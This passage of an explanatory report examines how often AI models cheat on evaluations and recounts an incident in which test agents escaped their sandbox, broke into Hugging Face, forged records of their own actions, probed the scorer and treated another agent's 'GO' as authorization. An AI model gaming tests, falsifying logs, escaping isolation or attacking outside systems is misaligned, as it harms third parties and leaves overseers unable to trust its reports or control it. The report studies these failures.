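Automatic monitors miss cases too. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating, AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of the cheating, a measured rate of 10% means a true rate of about 20%. AISI therefore describes its figures as lower bounds.

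*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a known weakness in each task so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent has used it. But the program can't count exploits of other weaknesses.

Because of these differences, no single figure can describe how often AI models cheat. A rate is useful mainly for comparing different models on the same test, or the same model under different instructions. These differences don't explain the range within Gray Swan's results, though, because all 20 models faced the same scenarios. That range must come from the models themselves, most likely from how their developers trained them.

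### Whether abler models cheat more

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear relationship, and neither did Kouremetis and colleagues. Both findings can be true because ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so it misses cases where a weak model may try to fool a test and fail. The other two studies counted all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

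In Dreadnode's results, a model's ability did not predict well how often it tried to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles when they had no instructions about cheating, but Opus tried to cheat on 65% of the puzzles and GPT-5.5 on 22%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, passed three and tried to cheat on 52%. Even on ImpossibleBench, the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

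The evidence suggests that a model's ability affects whether its cheating succeeds, while its training has more influence on whether it tries to cheat. Gray Swan's results fit this, since some of the most capable models had the lowest cheating rates.

The trend for OpenAI's models also suggests that developers can reduce cheating. METR found record levels of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. But these are three different measures, and OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness limits its result, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from learning them in training, but models may still notice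 that a scenario looks like a test.

AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, so falling cheating rates would not make scores reliable. A model that cheats undetected in 1% of runs could distort a benchmark more than one that cheats in 10% and is always caught. NIST notes that cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the rules.

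### Intent, misunderstanding or habit

Some cheating probably happens because models misunderstand what is allowed. According to Transformer, OpenAI blames Sol's behavior on "overeagerness to complete the task" and on reading instructions too permissively. A model that cheats because it assumes anything not forbidden is allowed should stop when told not to, and many models did. Claude Opus 4.8 went from trying to cheat on 65% of Dreadnode's puzzles to trying on none under the strictest instructions.

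Misunderstanding can't explain the rest of the cheating. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 still tried to cheat on 43.5% of the puzzles. In seven cases, models referred to the rule in their reasoning and then broke it. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, even though the researchers had told it to stop if it found a faulty test.

This was deliberate in the narrow sense that the model had the rule in its text and acted against it. But what a model writes about its reasons isn't reliable evidence of what caused its behavior, whether it admits cheating or says the action was allowed. The model that explained its addition by a method it hadn't used showed the same problem.

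Habits from training explain more of the pattern. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its work passes, and a model that stops to report a faulty test usually gets no reward. We would therefore expect a model trained this way to keep trying until something passes. That fits the results on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, where giving GPT-5 another way to finish reduced its cheating far more than strict wording did. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite research that found reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what the grader rewards than to what the user or developer intended.

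Cheating habits may spread beyond tests. InternetUA reports that in an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Agents also copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, based on six models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The behavior carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had already seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

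Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, and most also copied one labeled as rejected. The label had some effect, but an agent that was calculating how to get its work accepted would have avoided a method that had just failed. Copying it anyway looks more like continuing a pattern in the text.

These explanations suggest different remedies. Clearer instructions should fix misunderstandings, and changing the training rewards should weaken habits. If a model can recognize tests and hide what it does, evaluators won't be able to tell from the instructions or the scores whether the remedy worked.

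METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less cheating, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer points to a possible sign of this in Sol itself. Apollo Research, another AI safety group, found that Sol wrote about being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without mentioning it.

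## The break-in at Hugging Face for test answers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Most of them already had answers that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization.

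### A test with impossible tasks

ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a reported weakness in a program into a working attack. Its authors come from four research institutions, including UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute, according to Willison (2026). In each task, the agent has to break into a program and retrieve a flag, as in AISI's security tests. The agent may use only the specified weakness, and the instructions warn that any other method will fail.

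Many of the tasks can't be solved this way. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

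The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Models also cheated often on the coding tasks that researchers had deliberately made impossible, but OpenAI had not meant to make any of its tasks impossible.

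### Two models with reduced safeguards

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated too often in June for METR to measure its time horizon. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5% to Sol.

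OpenAI wanted to know the most these models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and used models that were less inclined to refuse. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public products, and no automated system monitored their chains of thought.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also reports that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings come from tests OpenAI ran after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

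### Who noticed what, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software |
| May 26 | Agents find a way onto the internet |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity brings the service down, and OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
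| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
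| August 26 | OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues publish their full reports |

The two companies' early accounts give different impressions of who noticed first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. At that point the company knew that an AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or whose. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it on its own systems.

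According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. The alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, which nobody yet connected with the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized that its own models were the intruder.

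Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the behavior that led to it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

### What the agents wanted and what they took

In July, OpenAI described the attack as a search for test solutions and said the models had obtained some from Hugging Face's database. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked by finding clues in records of other ExploitGym runs.

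Their evidence includes the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier found that 97 showed interest in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It labeled the scoring software as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. The two motives also overlap, because a record of a successful attempt could reveal both the solution and how the software scored it.

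The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also copied private files from CyberGym, a related security test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmarks. Hugging Face at first used stronger language about answer keys but softened it on July 30. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

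### A cheat that already worked

Within hours of starting the new message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper online. It describes a second check on whether the agent used the specified weakness, so these agents concluded that a scorer would read their records and fail them.

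OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to get around the nonexistent check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents tried three main approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, interfering with the scoring, and falsifying the records of their own actions. Falsifying the records partly worked. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, an agent had made a command appear to produce output it hadn't. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but seemed to print "SPOOFTEST".

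The agents also had trouble learning about the scoring because an agent stops running when it submits its work. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the message board when the scorer read the flag. Others tried this, and one such program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agents that submitted this way couldn't learn anything from it themselves, and some gave up much of their remaining time to get information for the others.

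### What the agents wrote about the rules

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

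Another possible explanation is that the agents took the setting for a simulation, in which an attack would harm nobody. The published reasoning gives this little support. One agent called what it had found "a massive real HF security breach artifact". Another wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". This second agent paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then went ahead as though this were permission.

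A few agents refused, but ethical objections seldom changed more than the details of what an agent did. One agent read about the attack on the message board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." In another exchange, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed, though it was already using a computer that agents had hacked.

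No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of all the records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered warning someone. One dismissed the idea because reporting the exposed credentials wasn't its task.

When agents wrote about avoiding detection, they nearly always meant automated checks. At least 20% showed clear interest in altering their records, or around half under a looser definition. Their stated reasons always concerned the scorer. They seemed less worried about their chains of thought, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A scorer with access to the full record could have read those too.

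In one exception, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labeled it "isolated diagnostics", which would have misled any employee who read the label.

The chains of thought may not report everything that influenced the agents, but the agents' actions support much of what they wrote. Agents that discussed faking their records later built and tested tools for doing it. The search for rarer behavior is less reliable. There was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Its account of the mislabeled code change didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

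OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators examined, which left out both the training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Score-seeking, misunderstanding or deception

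In its first statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. This explains why the trouble centered on tasks that no model could solve, and why information about the scorer was so attractive to the models. Training probably contributed. OpenAI reviewed its records and found a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place that held the original, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

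But wanting a high score doesn't alone explain why agents gave up their own chances to help others. Some helped with tasks that weren't theirs, or joined the attack without clearly knowing how it would help them pass. OpenAI acknowledges that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether. It had trained the research model to collaborate, and it suspects that this training carried over to tasks the agents were supposed to do alone. The agents may have had two habits, trying to pass and helping other agents, which reinforced each other once the message board existed.

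Agents misunderstanding the rules is a weaker explanation, because so many of them stated the boundary correctly before crossing it. Misunderstanding may explain part of what happened later, since agents tended to treat messages from other agents as instructions, and some may have taken a "GO" for real authorization. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

Whether the agents were deceptive depends partly on whom they were trying to fool. Forging a record so that a scorer will accept a false account is deception in the ordinary sense, whether or not the model has anything like a human intention. The evidence for this kind of deception is strong, because agents stated the purpose and then built the tools. There is much less evidence of a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff. That is only somewhat reassuring, because people rely on automated scorers and records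 to find out what models have done, so a method that fools a scorer could also fool the person who reads its results.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly ordinary. He complains that its technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, although the summary OpenAI published the same day quotes some. OpenAI's explanation in terms of rewards and broken tasks seems right as far as it goes, but an ordinary cause can have serious effects when over a thousand agents act together.

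### Reasoning without a set problem

The agents solved many problems that weren't part of any test. They found flaws in real software that its makers didn't know about, so they can't have copied these flaws from their training data. They then combined the flaws with stolen credentials and, in under 13 hours, went from running commands on a single machine at Hugging Face to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

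After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written them. As with the Enigma message, the method was old but the agents decided on their own to use it, which is some evidence of general reasoning.

The result is still better evidence of what the group can do than of what a single agent can do. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any given step. One agent working alone would almost never complete all ten. If 700 agents try each step independently and share what they find, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them works out a given step, and about a 99% chance that the group completes all ten. The real agents weren't independent and the steps weren't equally hard, but sharing must have helped a great deal.

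Hacking also suits this kind of search because, as in mathematics and codebreaking, an agent usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. The agents did worse when they had to interpret unclear evidence. They noticed that their computers sometimes restarted, and several used very few examples to make confident predictions about when the next restarts would happen, which turned out to be wrong. One agent announced a risky step and gave others only about 40 seconds to object.

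Their belief in the second check was more reasonable, since the published paper described one. But they spent days trying to get around it without establishing that OpenAI used it. Even if they had fooled the scorer, a pass on an impossible task would not have measured their ability to do it. The evidence of their hacking skill is in the records of the attack and would not have appeared in their ExploitGym scores.
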